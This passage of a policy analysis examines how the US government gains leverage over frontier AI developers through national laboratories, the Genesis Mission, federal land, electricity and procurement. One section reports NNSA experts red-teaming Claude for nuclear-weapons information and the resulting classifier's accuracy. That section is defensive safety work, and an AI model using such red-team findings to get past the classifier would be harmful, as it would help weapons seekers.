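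The lack of safety conditions therefore does not show that Chinese developers would have refused them. Beijing instead used its influence to build a domestic chip industry, and switching to domestic chips is expensive for developers. Much of their code runs best on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and adapting it to Huawei's takes time and may still produce worse results. As a hypothetical example, if state help were worth $100 million to a developer and switching chips cost it $80 million, the developer would refuse any safety condition that cost more than $20 million.

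## US national laboratories and frontier AI companies since 2025

In the United States, the largest AI companies have been giving compute to the government, whereas Beijing can withhold chips that Chinese developers badly want. Since 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have promised models, software or cloud credits to the Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories. The laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but they mainly offer AI companies knowledge, data and facilities. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the department.

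### OpenAI's models on Venado

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, opened in April 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a similar reasoning model on the machine, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories to share. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, which had always been the plan, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that the machine was running OpenAI's o3 model by 28 August.

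In this deal the government supplied the computer and OpenAI supplied the model. OpenAI received no chip-hours for its own training, so *q* in the acceptance condition was zero and compute gave the government no leverage. The benefit to OpenAI was probably political and commercial. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that the company presented the deal as part of an effort to work with the Trump administration and support American leadership.

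OpenAI also trusted the security of a classified government network enough to run a strong model there, though it had released a slightly better one, GPT-5, three weeks earlier.

### The Genesis Mission and its consortium

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order directed the Energy Department to build a "closed-loop" experimentation platform from federal supercomputers and data, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). In a closed loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, automated equipment carries it out, and the results help the system choose the next one.

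On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, chip makers and cloud companies. Of the five developers whose compute fleets Epoch AI estimated, only Meta was missing. The signatories had either responded to a request for information or already had projects with the department, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

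Memorandums of this kind usually record intentions and create few enforceable duties. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes Oracle's agreement as non-binding. Under a multi-year partnership, Anthropic provides AI tools and technical expertise to help researchers connect its models to laboratory data and instruments.

The department did announce one term, which is that products made for the mission must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that they should not depend on one maker's chips. This protects the government's ability to use other suppliers, because a laboratory can switch without rebuilding its software. The term does not affect how a developer tests or releases its commercial models.

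The department next set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, almost certainly in February 2026. A company called TechWerx administers it. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, gives the February date, and ExecutiveGov's report on the launch, *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Consortium*, advertised an upcoming conference on 18 March. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, dates the consortium to May.

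Published membership figures differ even more. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) counted 41 companies, non-profit groups and philanthropies, plus its own laboratories and sites. In the same week, Burt reported more than 340 members, including 157 companies and 142 universities. He may have been counting the organisations in the first 278 research teams the department selected, since Wilkinson reports that these teams included more companies than universities. By late November the consortium had about 70 members.

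### The value of the $2.4 billion pledge

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the consortium. The table lists their pledges, taken from MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, alongside the federal commitments announced in July.

| Source of support | Amount | Period |
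|---|---|---|
| More than 15 federal agencies | over $5 billion | at least fiscal 2026 and 2027 |
| Nvidia | $1 billion | five years |
| AMD | $500 million | – |
| OpenAI | $200 million | – |
| Anthropic and Google | $150 million each | – |
| AMP and Emerald AI | $100 million each | – |
| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | up to three years |
| Armada, Crusoe and Micron | $50 million each | – |

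The companies' pledges come to almost half the federal sum, but the two are hard to compare. According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, the companies promised credits and tools, not cash, and the White House did not explain how it valued them or how agencies would divide them. Nvidia's share averages only $200 million a year. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, it covers university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, and Nvidia has not said how much each will get. Some of it may go to companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

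At $2.74 an hour per chip, $2.4 billion would rent about 100,000 H100s for a year. The pledges will provide much less computing than that, because they also cover software and quantum research. Credits in dollars also buy less when rents rise. Amazon's $50 million would buy 18 million chip-hours at $2.74, but only 8.4 million at the $5.97 Amazon was asking for reserved H100s in October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026) that it was unclear how companies would set aside computing power for researchers while cloud capacity was scarce.

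The pledges are small for the frontier developers. Anthropic's $150 million pledge equals about 16 hours of revenue at its October rate. The actual cost to Anthropic may be lower, since the company pays for the chips and electricity behind the donated access, not the list price. In a chip shortage, though, the cost is closer to the list price, because a chip that serves a government researcher cannot serve a paying customer.

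The federal $5 billion consists of commitments by many agencies, so it is not all cash in hand either. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the agencies as contributing research awards, datasets and facilities. FedScoop reported that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027.

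The Energy Department's funding for 2027 was still uncertain in late November. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for its AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for work related to Genesis, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, said it was "limited by funding", which was why partnerships mattered. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also disputed claims that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis.

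Gil put industry's total commitments at $2.5 billion. The department had already announced more than $800 million of partner support in July, so most of that $800 million must overlap with the $2.4 billion. Microsoft, which was not among the 11 companies, had pledged $60 million in July, two-thirds of it in cloud and AI credits over three years and the rest in engineering help.

Federal grants also bring in private resources. Applicants for large-team awards from a $293 million fund needed a private-sector partner. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) describes one such team, which won $60 million over three years to use AI in designing and running nuclear reactors. Its industry partners promised more than $200 million in shared costs and another $30 million in capital, so the federal award is about a fifth of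 the total. The teams usually keep their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

### Solstice, Equinox, Lux and Discovery

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced four supercomputers that it would build with private investment. Its partners are Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice and Equinox at Argonne, and AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise for Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Reuters reported that at Oak Ridge the companies would provide the computers and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. AMD valued the Oak Ridge partnership at about $1 billion in public and private funding.

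The companies may therefore use part of the machines for their own purposes. The October 2025 announcements did not specify how the government and the companies would divide the computing hours or who would own the chips, and the government's leverage depends on both. Renting a machine of Solstice's planned size for a year would cost about $6 billion at market rates. If the companies kept half the hours, the department would control about $3 billion worth. If the companies also owned the chips, they might be able to take them back when the agreement ended.

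A company will join this kind of deal only if it expects to get back at least as much value as it puts in. Suppose it spends $4 billion on a machine and keeps computing time worth $3 billion to it. The site, the electricity supply and the association with a national laboratory must then be worth at least another $1 billion. If they are worth $1.2 billion, the department can impose conditions that cost the company up to $200 million. The conditions would apply to the investors, which are chip makers, a server maker and a cloud company. They would affect a frontier developer only if it rented some of the computing time, for example from Oracle.

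Lux was originally scheduled to open in early 2026, Equinox to open in the first half of 2026, and Discovery to arrive in 2028. In October 2026, Constantin still listed building the department's largest supercomputer, at Argonne, as one of the tasks in Nvidia's partnership.

Los Alamos is also getting two new machines, Mission and Vision, from HPE and Nvidia. NNSA (2026) expects them to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. It credits the laboratory's long collaboration with Nvidia for processors better suited to its hardest calculations, including faster access to memory. The weapons laboratories influenced computer design in the same way in the 1950s, when they commissioned LARC and Stretch, though they are now a much smaller share of the market.

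### What companies cannot buy from anyone else

The laboratories' knowledge of nuclear weapons has no private substitute. American law treats weapons design information as secret from the moment it exists, even if someone outside government worked it out. A developer needs the government's permission to collect it for testing models, and retired weapons designers cannot legally sell it.

The laboratories and other agencies also have data that developers cannot copy from the internet. The White House's list for the Genesis Mission includes more than 150 petabytes from NASA's telescopes and spacecraft, health and genetic records from the Million Veteran Program, and decades of NNSA data and specialised test facilities. *White House Orders AI for Science* describes the mission as a plan to share such data and resources with leading AI companies. Much of the data must be prepared before AI can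 use it. Gil said that this is different from putting a dataset on a website, and that the laboratories had prepared hundreds of datasets so far.

Experimental facilities can produce new data on request. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads a project to have AI design and run particle accelerators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). A developer could build a chemistry laboratory but is very unlikely to build a large accelerator just to improve a model.

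The laboratories' expert users are also valuable to developers. Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI held a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" across several laboratories before its December 2025 agreement. A developer can hire physicists, but it would take years to assemble a group with the same range of skills, and only the government can give them security clearances. On the laboratories' classified networks, these scientists can test a model on problems they could not put to an ordinary chatbot.

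Data and expertise also differ from compute in what the state gives up by providing them. A university cannot use supercomputer hours that have gone to OpenAI, but several developers can learn from the same dataset. The state could therefore offer every frontier developer access to its data without turning researchers away. It would have to prepare the data and accept the risk of a leak, which could be very serious for weapons data or health records.

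### The classifier for nuclear-weapons queries

Anthropic's work with NNSA shows how a laboratory's expertise can affect a commercial product. In April 2024, NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it give dangerous nuclear information. The tests took place in a top-secret environment, and Anthropic believed Claude was the first frontier model to be used in one, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was to run until February 2025.

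NNSA used this testing to draw up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. Anthropic used the list, which presumably did not reveal the secrets behind it, to develop a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. The company tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts rather than customers' conversations, and NNSA checked whether it had classified them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

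Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones. Anthropic gives an overall accuracy of 96 percent. If both figures come from the same test, about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2 percent of those would produce an overall error of about 4 percent.

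That would leave only about 75 harmless prompts, too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even with no errors in 75 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 4 percent, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of attempts. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about reactors or nuclear history would produce 40,000 false alarms. Anthropic nevertheless deployed the classifier on Claude's real traffic and said early results suggested it worked well there.

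The government thus helped to change how a frontier developer runs its main product without giving it any computing time. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that the sensitivity of nuclear information made the risk hard for a company to assess alone. Without the government's help, Anthropic could have built a filter from public information, but it might have missed warning signs that only weapons experts would recognise.

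But Anthropic also wanted the safeguard. Blocking nuclear-weapons queries costs it almost no revenue, and an incident could cost it a great deal, so *C* may have been close to zero or negative. Its cooperation therefore doesn't show that it would have accepted an expensive condition, such as delaying a release, to keep NNSA's help.

NNSA would also find it hard to threaten to withdraw. If it stopped helping Anthropic, Claude might become more useful to someone trying to build a bomb, which is what NNSA wants to prevent. Its position resembles that of Muthoo's corrupt policeman, who gains nothing by carrying out his threat. NNSA also loses some leverage once it has handed over the list, especially as Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But new models may have new abilities, so developers will probably want the experts'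 help again.

### Dependence on companies and influence over them

The table summarises who supplies what.

| Arrangement | Government supplies | Companies supply |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | supercomputer, classified network, expert users | OpenAI's models |
| Nuclear classifier | list of warning signs, red-teaming, checks on results | Claude and the classifier |
| Genesis research teams | grants, laboratory supercomputers, data | models, software, credits, shared costs |
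| Lux and Discovery | site | computers and capital |

These arrangements can be read as making the government dependent on the companies. PYMNTS argued that the Genesis Mission effectively made the existing hyperscalers and chip makers gatekeepers of federally backed scientific computing. Gil's remarks about funding support this view, as does the rule that large teams must find a private partner.

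The government depends much less on any one frontier developer than on Nvidia. OpenAI's $200 million is 8 percent of industry's commitments. If OpenAI left, Anthropic or Google could supply similar models, and the laboratories would keep their own supercomputers. Nvidia would be far harder to replace because it accounts for 40 percent of the commitments and its chips power Venado and will power Solstice, Mission and Vision. AMD's machines at Oak Ridge give the Department of Energy an alternative, but moving code between the two makers' chips takes time. The laboratories therefore depend more on hardware suppliers than on the developers whose models a government would want to test.

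The other reading is that expertise and prestige give the government influence that a count of chips would miss. The classifier is good evidence for expertise, but the evidence for prestige is weaker. OpenAI evidently valued its early deal with Los Alamos, but a partnership signed by two dozen organisations doesn't set any of them apart from its rivals. A government that wanted to use recognition as leverage would have to limit how many companies receive it, as South Korea did with its national AI teams.

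So far the US government does not appear to have used either asset to obtain binding commitments about frontier models. The department's December 2025 and July 2026 announcements do not require developers to submit their commercial models for testing, delay a release or meet a security standard for their weights. Press accounts of the October pledges mention no such requirements either. The memorandums may contain further terms. The consortium's working groups deal with model validation and data standards, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils Genesis Mission Consortium to spur partnerships*, but this work is part of building the government's scientific platform.

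Scientific data and facilities might be a better basis for conditions than nuclear expertise. The department could credibly threaten to withhold an accelerator's results from a developer, because doing so would make no one less safe and other companies would be glad to use them. It could require, for example, that its experts test any model trained on the data before release. As with compute, though, the developer could keep its main model out of the test, by training only a specialised science model on the data.

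Offers of safety testing are also prone to adverse selection. NNSA was able to improve Claude because Anthropic gave it access for more than a year. A developer that cared less about nuclear misuse would have less reason to grant that access.

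## Federal land, electricity and permits for AI data centres

Governments might have more leverage over AI developers through land, electricity and permits than through public compute. Developers can do without a national laboratory's data, but they need a site, a power supply and permits to run a data centre. Only governments can grant the permits, and they also own a great deal of land and regulate the electricity grid.

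A company that cannot get a permit in one place can try to build in another, so the government's leverage is whatever the company would lose by going elsewhere, which is mostly time. In 2025 US President Joe Biden offered federal sites in return for commitments on security, model evaluation and clean power. Six months later President Donald Trump dropped those conditions and eased permitting.

### The conditions in Executive Order 14141

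Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites to lease to private companies. They were to choose the companies by the end of June, with construction starting by January 2026 and the sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

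The order covered "frontier AI data centers", meaning those able to train a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its time. It targeted frontier developers, unlike the public compute programmes in Europe and Britain. The departments were also to choose at least one consortium of smaller organisations if a qualified one applied.

Companies would have had to pay fair market value for the land and cover the costs of environmental reviews, new transmission lines and eventual decommissioning. In the acceptance condition, *g* equalled *m*. Companies got no discount in return for accepting the conditions, so the attraction had to be speed. The order directed agencies to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025, and the Energy Department to find places near the sites where the grid had spare capacity.

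In return, the departments were to write conditions into the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed. Companies had to follow government standards for protecting their buildings, equipment and model weights. They had to disclose who their investors were and offer the government access to models for national security work at market rates or better. They also had to plan to make spare computing power available to start-ups.

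The evaluation condition required a company to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, which was then the Commerce Department's body for testing models. It covered models that the company developed, ran or stored at the site, so it would still apply if a developer trained a model elsewhere and only served customers from federal land. But the memorandum was to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations", and the order did not require models to be tested before release or to pass any test. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, so this condition would have added little to *C* for them.

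The electricity condition was much more demanding. A company had to obtain enough new clean power, deliverable to the site, to match the data centre's use in every hour. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Building that much new generation by the end of 2027 would have been very difficult.

### What Executive Order 14318 changed

Trump's Executive Order 14318 revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025. The table compares the two orders, using the text of the later one from *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025).

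| Subject | Executive Order 14141 | Executive Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Main projects covered | frontier AI data centres on federal sites | AI data centres needing more than 100 megawatts, and projects that supply them, on any land |
| Money | companies pay all costs, including market rent | possible loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Electricity | new clean power, matched hourly | no clean-power condition; gas and coal equipment can qualify for help |
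| Security | standards for facilities and model weights | no general standard; leases on military bases are subject to security considerations |
| Model evaluation | memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | none |
| Start-ups | plan to offer them spare compute | none |
| Permits | priority for federal sites | more exemptions from environmental review, and faster permits on federal and private land |

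The new order weakened the government's bargaining position in other ways besides removing conditions. It directed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up permits on private land too, which gave companies considering a federal site a better alternative. It also presumed that financial help covering less than half of a project's cost gives the government too little control to require an environmental review. A company could therefore receive a large federal loan without the review that federal involvement might otherwise have triggered.

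The order does not prohibit the Energy Department from negotiating security or evaluation conditions in its own leases, but officials no longer have instructions to do so. The department issued its first request for proposals in September 2025, after the revocation, so frontier developers never had to decide whether faster access to federal land was worth accepting Biden's conditions.

### Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River

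The Energy Department asked for ideas about 16 of its sites in April 2025 and chose four of them in July. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* said the department could select partners by the end of the year. The department took until July 2026 to name companies for two sites, and none of the four appears to have a working AI data centre yet.

| Site | Company chosen | Planned data centre | Latest known position |
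|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | none announced | – | selection was due in December 2025 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | none | – | department turned down the proposals for now |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 gigawatts | lease still to be signed in August 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt | chosen to negotiate a lease in July 2026 |

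The Idaho offer came first and covered tens of thousands of acres. Two law firms described its terms. According to Holland & Knight's *DOE opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers*, companies would pay rent mainly in cash and receive no funding. They would have 6 to 18 months to obtain permits and finance, one to two years to build, and at least ten years to operate. They could also discuss providing the department with computing power, so the government might have received compute in exchange for land. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* adds that the department would not share its electricity network, water rights or fibre connections. Neither firm mentions a requirement for model evaluations.

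At Oak Ridge the department offered two parcels, of 95 and 150 acres. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that companies submitted proposals before the December 2025 deadline, but that the department later set them aside to concentrate on leases at Paducah and at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio. A spokesman said the department might still use Oak Ridge for data centres. The episode shows that the department could not advance every site at once, even with companies willing to build.

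Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the data centre there, and NextEra will build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The department expects construction to finish in 2031. These gas plants would have met Biden's clean-power condition only if they captured nearly all their carbon dioxide.

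NNSA, which runs Savannah River, offered ten tracts totalling 3,103 acres, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. NNSA chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease for a data centre that would generate about 2 gigawatts of its own power, first from gas and later from nuclear. The selection is not a final award, because the project still needs a lease, permits, and safety and security reviews, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*.

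Neither Brookfield nor Amentum trains frontier models. Brookfield was still talking to possible users of the Paducah site in July, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The department could require Brookfield to rent only to developers that accept model evaluations. But Brookfield would then have fewer possible tenants and would want the department to charge it less rent or help in some other way. A developer with other places to rent could ignore the site.

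The government's largest project is at Portsmouth, which was not one of the four. Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky* describes plans there for a 10-gigawatt data centre and 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation. A group led by SoftBank, the Japanese investor that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is developing it. That stake might make OpenAI a natural tenant, but it would also give SoftBank a reason to resist conditions that burdened OpenAI.

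### Why electricity is scarcer than land

A company could lease thousands of acres under the Idaho offer and still have no electricity, so a site alone is not enough. Anthropic's interest in old coal plants and former cryptocurrency miners' sites also suggests that electricity is scarce.

A large new customer normally has to ask a utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and power stations can serve the new load, and may have to build more before it can supply full power. Some companies request connections in several places but build in only one, so the utility cannot be sure which projects will be built. In many parts of the United States, the process takes years.

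On-site gas generation can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection, but large gas turbines are also scarce. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of them, and by 2025 buyers faced waits of several years. A faster permit cannot shorten the wait for a turbine. If a turbine will arrive in three years and the rest of the site takes two years to build, the site will be ready at the same time whether the permit comes immediately or in a year. Officials could then get nothing from the builder in return for speeding up the permit.

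A government with good industrial connections might also help developers get turbines. Rigzone reports that GE Vernova is one of the prospective American members of the group funding Portsmouth's gas plants. If GE Vernova's membership moved Portsmouth up the queue for turbines, the government would be offering something that a company on private land could not easily get.

Local opposition can also delay or stop a project. Both counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoria on data centres, although these do not apply in the city itself, according to Pounds. In southern Idaho, Copia Digital wants to build on about 3,000 acres of federal land near a major electricity substation. A commissioner in one of the two counties involved said there was too little water and electricity for the project, according to KIVI-TV's *Data center eyed for Jerome, Lincoln desert where Lava Ridge stalled*.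 County commissioners can only advise on projects on federal land, so a company that fears local refusal has a stronger reason to choose such a site. But the company would still face a federal review, which in Copia's case was at least a year from formally starting.

### Who controls the supply

In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, while states regulate sales to final customers and usually decide where power stations can go. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system. Such rules could give the federal government some of the states' control over connections and make it harder for one state to use a slow connection as leverage.

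A data centre on federal land can still need state approval. At Paducah, Big Rivers Electric will provide wholesale power and a local cooperative will deliver it, but the Kentucky Public Service Commission has to approve their agreement. Kentucky can therefore delay a project that the federal government supports on federal land.

Electricity regulators must usually base their decisions on matters such as reliable supply and fair prices. They may lack the legal power to require a safety test of an AI model and the staff to judge one. The Energy and Commerce Departments have more interest and expertise in AI risks, but neither controls most grid connections. Combining that expertise with control over grid connections would take a new law, which could instead require the safety test directly.

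In August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott directed a pause on grid approvals for data centres. Most of Texas is on a separate grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), that is largely outside the authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The state can therefore delay connections there with little federal involvement.

The pause could stop only projects that still needed approval. A campus already drawing power, such as the one OpenAI uses in Abilene, could keep running, and a site that generated all its own electricity would have no grid connection to approve. ERCOT also serves only about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand. El Paso and parts of the Panhandle and East Texas are on other grids, so pausing ERCOT's approvals would not by itself affect projects there.

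A general pause also gives a state little leverage unless the state will lift it for companies that meet its terms. Texas could, for example, let a data centre connect if its operator agreed to cut power use during shortages. A 2025 state law already requires large new users on the ERCOT grid to be able to do this in an emergency. Companies can accept this condition because they also need a reliable grid and can move some of their computing to another site for a few hours. They would lose much more if a state lifted the pause only for companies that delayed their new models.

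### What a gigawatt of electricity is worth

Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 implies about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Renting that many H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $21.6 billion, or 165 times the market value of a year on Isambard-AI. A company that has to wait a year for power would lose less than $21.6 billion, because it can also postpone many of its costs.

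Paducah's $100 billion budget gives a rough idea of those costs. A Brookfield spokesperson told WTOP News that about 30 percent would go on construction and the rest on equipment such as servers and chips. The site will support a little over 1.2 gigawatts of computing equipment, according to Rigzone. That implies about $58 billion of equipment and $25 billion of construction per gigawatt.

If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings last twenty, the equipment costs about $11.7 billion a year and the buildings about $1.3 billion. Electricity would add about $0.8 billion a year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, allowing half a gigawatt for cooling and other needs, as at Paducah. That leaves $7.9 billion of the $21.6 billion, slightly more than a third. The table shows how this changes with the rental price, and if the builder has already bought the chips and cannot use them elsewhere.

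| Rent per H100-hour | Gross rental value per year | Loss if the builder postpones everything | Loss if the equipment sits idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.92 | $15.1 billion | $1.4 billion | $14.3 billion |
| $2.74 | $21.6 billion | $7.9 billion | $20.8 billion |
| $3.80 | $30.0 billion | $16.2 billion | $29.2 billion |

The lowest price is October's market rent after a 30 percent fall, and the highest is the more cautious of the earlier estimates for Anthropic's Colossus lease. A 30 percent fall in rents would remove more than four-fifths of the value of avoiding a delay, because the builder's costs would stay the same. By contrast, a government that can delay a finished data centre full of chips has a lot of leverage whatever the rent.

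These figures combine the mix of chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 with the cost of equipment for a future site. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of them should be worth more if rents don't fall. But a builder that opens a year late can operate for a year longer, so some of the lost income is only postponed. The $7.9 billion should be treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A government's leverage is limited to the value of the time it saves a developer. If a federal site lets a developer open a data centre three months earlier than its next best site would, the gain is about $2 billion, or 15 times the value of a year on Isambard-AI. The developer could accept substantial conditions in return. If delaying a release costs it $156 million a week, as in the earlier calculation for Anthropic, $2 billion would compensate it for almost 13 weeks of delay.

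However, the company gains those three months once, while a lease may impose conditions for ten years or more. Spread over ten years, $2 billion is $200 million a year. A developer might accept security inspections and regular model evaluations for that amount. It would refuse to delay four major releases a year by two weeks each, which would cost $1.25 billion a year at $156 million a week.

The same calculation suggests that the largest cost of Biden's electricity condition could have been delay. If hourly matched clean power cost $40 more per megawatt-hour than gas power (an invented figure), a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment would pay about $525 million more a year. Waiting an extra year for the clean power plants would cost $7.9 billion, as much as paying the higher price for fifteen years. The condition would therefore be fairly cheap unless a company had to wait longer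 for clean power than for gas, in which case it would be very expensive.

### Exchanging faster approval for security and public benefits

Biden's order was the most developed attempt to trade faster approval for conditions, but people have continued to discuss the idea since the order ended. RAND has studied incentives for AI companies to improve their security, and a government could offer faster approval for data centres as one such incentive. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, has instead demanded benefits for the public.

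Security requirements are a promising condition for this kind of deal. Stronger locks, separate networks and protected hardware are cheaper to design into a new building than to add later, and inspectors can check them on site. The developer also benefits if the measures stop a rival or a foreign government from stealing its model, which offsets part of their cost. RAND researchers argued in 2024 that protecting model weights from the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies, and a government could offer that help along with the permit.

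But a thief needs only one copy of a model. If a developer runs the same model at ten sites and only the one on federal land meets the higher standard, the thief can attack one of the others. A condition that protects the weights wherever the developer stores them would work better, but it would cost more, and the government would face the usual problem of persuading a developer to accept firm-wide rules in return for help with one site.

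Public-benefit conditions can help people near a data centre even if the company's other sites offer nothing. They might include protection against higher electricity bills, limits on water use or payments to local services. The authorities that control the power supply also have a direct interest in such terms. At Paducah, NextEra plans more generation and storage than the campus needs and will send the excess electricity to the regional grid. The Energy Department presents this as consistent with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which aims to protect other customers from the cost of new data centres.

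Paducah is evidence that companies will make expensive commitments about electricity, but NextEra can also earn money by selling the surplus. The campus would also need most of the new generation even without a pledge.

### Building somewhere else

Private land is the most obvious alternative to a federal site. It is usually easy to find outside cities, and a company that buys it can avoid a long negotiation with a federal landlord. Former nuclear sites also have complications. At Paducah, for example, the department does not expect to finish the cleanup until 2065, according to WTOP News. But these sites may already have roads, water and transmission lines, which the Paducah partners say will speed up the work. A government that wants a better price for its land should therefore offer sites with unused grid capacity, which was the aim of Biden's order.

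A company with its own generators can avoid some grid approvals. xAI did this in Memphis, where it used gas turbines to start running Colossus before it had a full grid connection. But generators need air-quality permits, a fuel supply and often a gas pipeline, so governments still have some control. They could credibly make quick approval depend on pollution limits, since permitting already involves checking pollution. They would have much less justification for refusing an air permit because a company had not submitted an AI model for testing.

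Being able to build in another state protects a company from any single state government. Texas has abundant land and energy, so a pause there may be costly, but a company can shift its next project to Ohio or Kentucky. The threat to leave is strongest before construction. Once a company has spent billions of dollars on buildings and substations, it cannot easily move them, and the state could demand more in return for the remaining approvals. A careful company would therefore insist on having its permits and power contract before it builds.

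Developers can avoid American permitting by building abroad, and some Gulf states have cheap energy and are eager to host data centres. But a company may need a US export licence to ship advanced American chips there. The US government can therefore attach security conditions to a foreign site even though it doesn't control the land or the electricity, and it can apply the same conditions to every country that wants the chips. US state governments have no comparable way to influence projects beyond their borders.

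Governments also compete to host data centres, which makes conditions harder to impose. More than thirty American states give data centres tax breaks. Andy Barr, a congressman from Kentucky, said he had personally lobbied Wright for the Paducah project, which the department expects to create 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. Suppose two states each expect benefits worth $300 million from a data centre, and the company likes both sites equally. If one state sets conditions that would cost the company $100 million, the other can win the project with conditions that cost $50 million. They can keep undercutting each other until they are paying the company to come, and either state would still gain from hosting the data centre as long as its subsidy was below $300 million.

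## The government as customer: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government with no chips, land or electricity to offer can still influence a developer by setting conditions on what it buys. The American armed services did this with computer makers in the 1950s, when they were those companies' main customers. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried it with Anthropic, which was one of several suppliers and had many other customers. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its last limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government stopped buying from the company and tried to cut it off from its other customers.

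### Federal contracts in 2025

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had built special versions for them called Claude Gov. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

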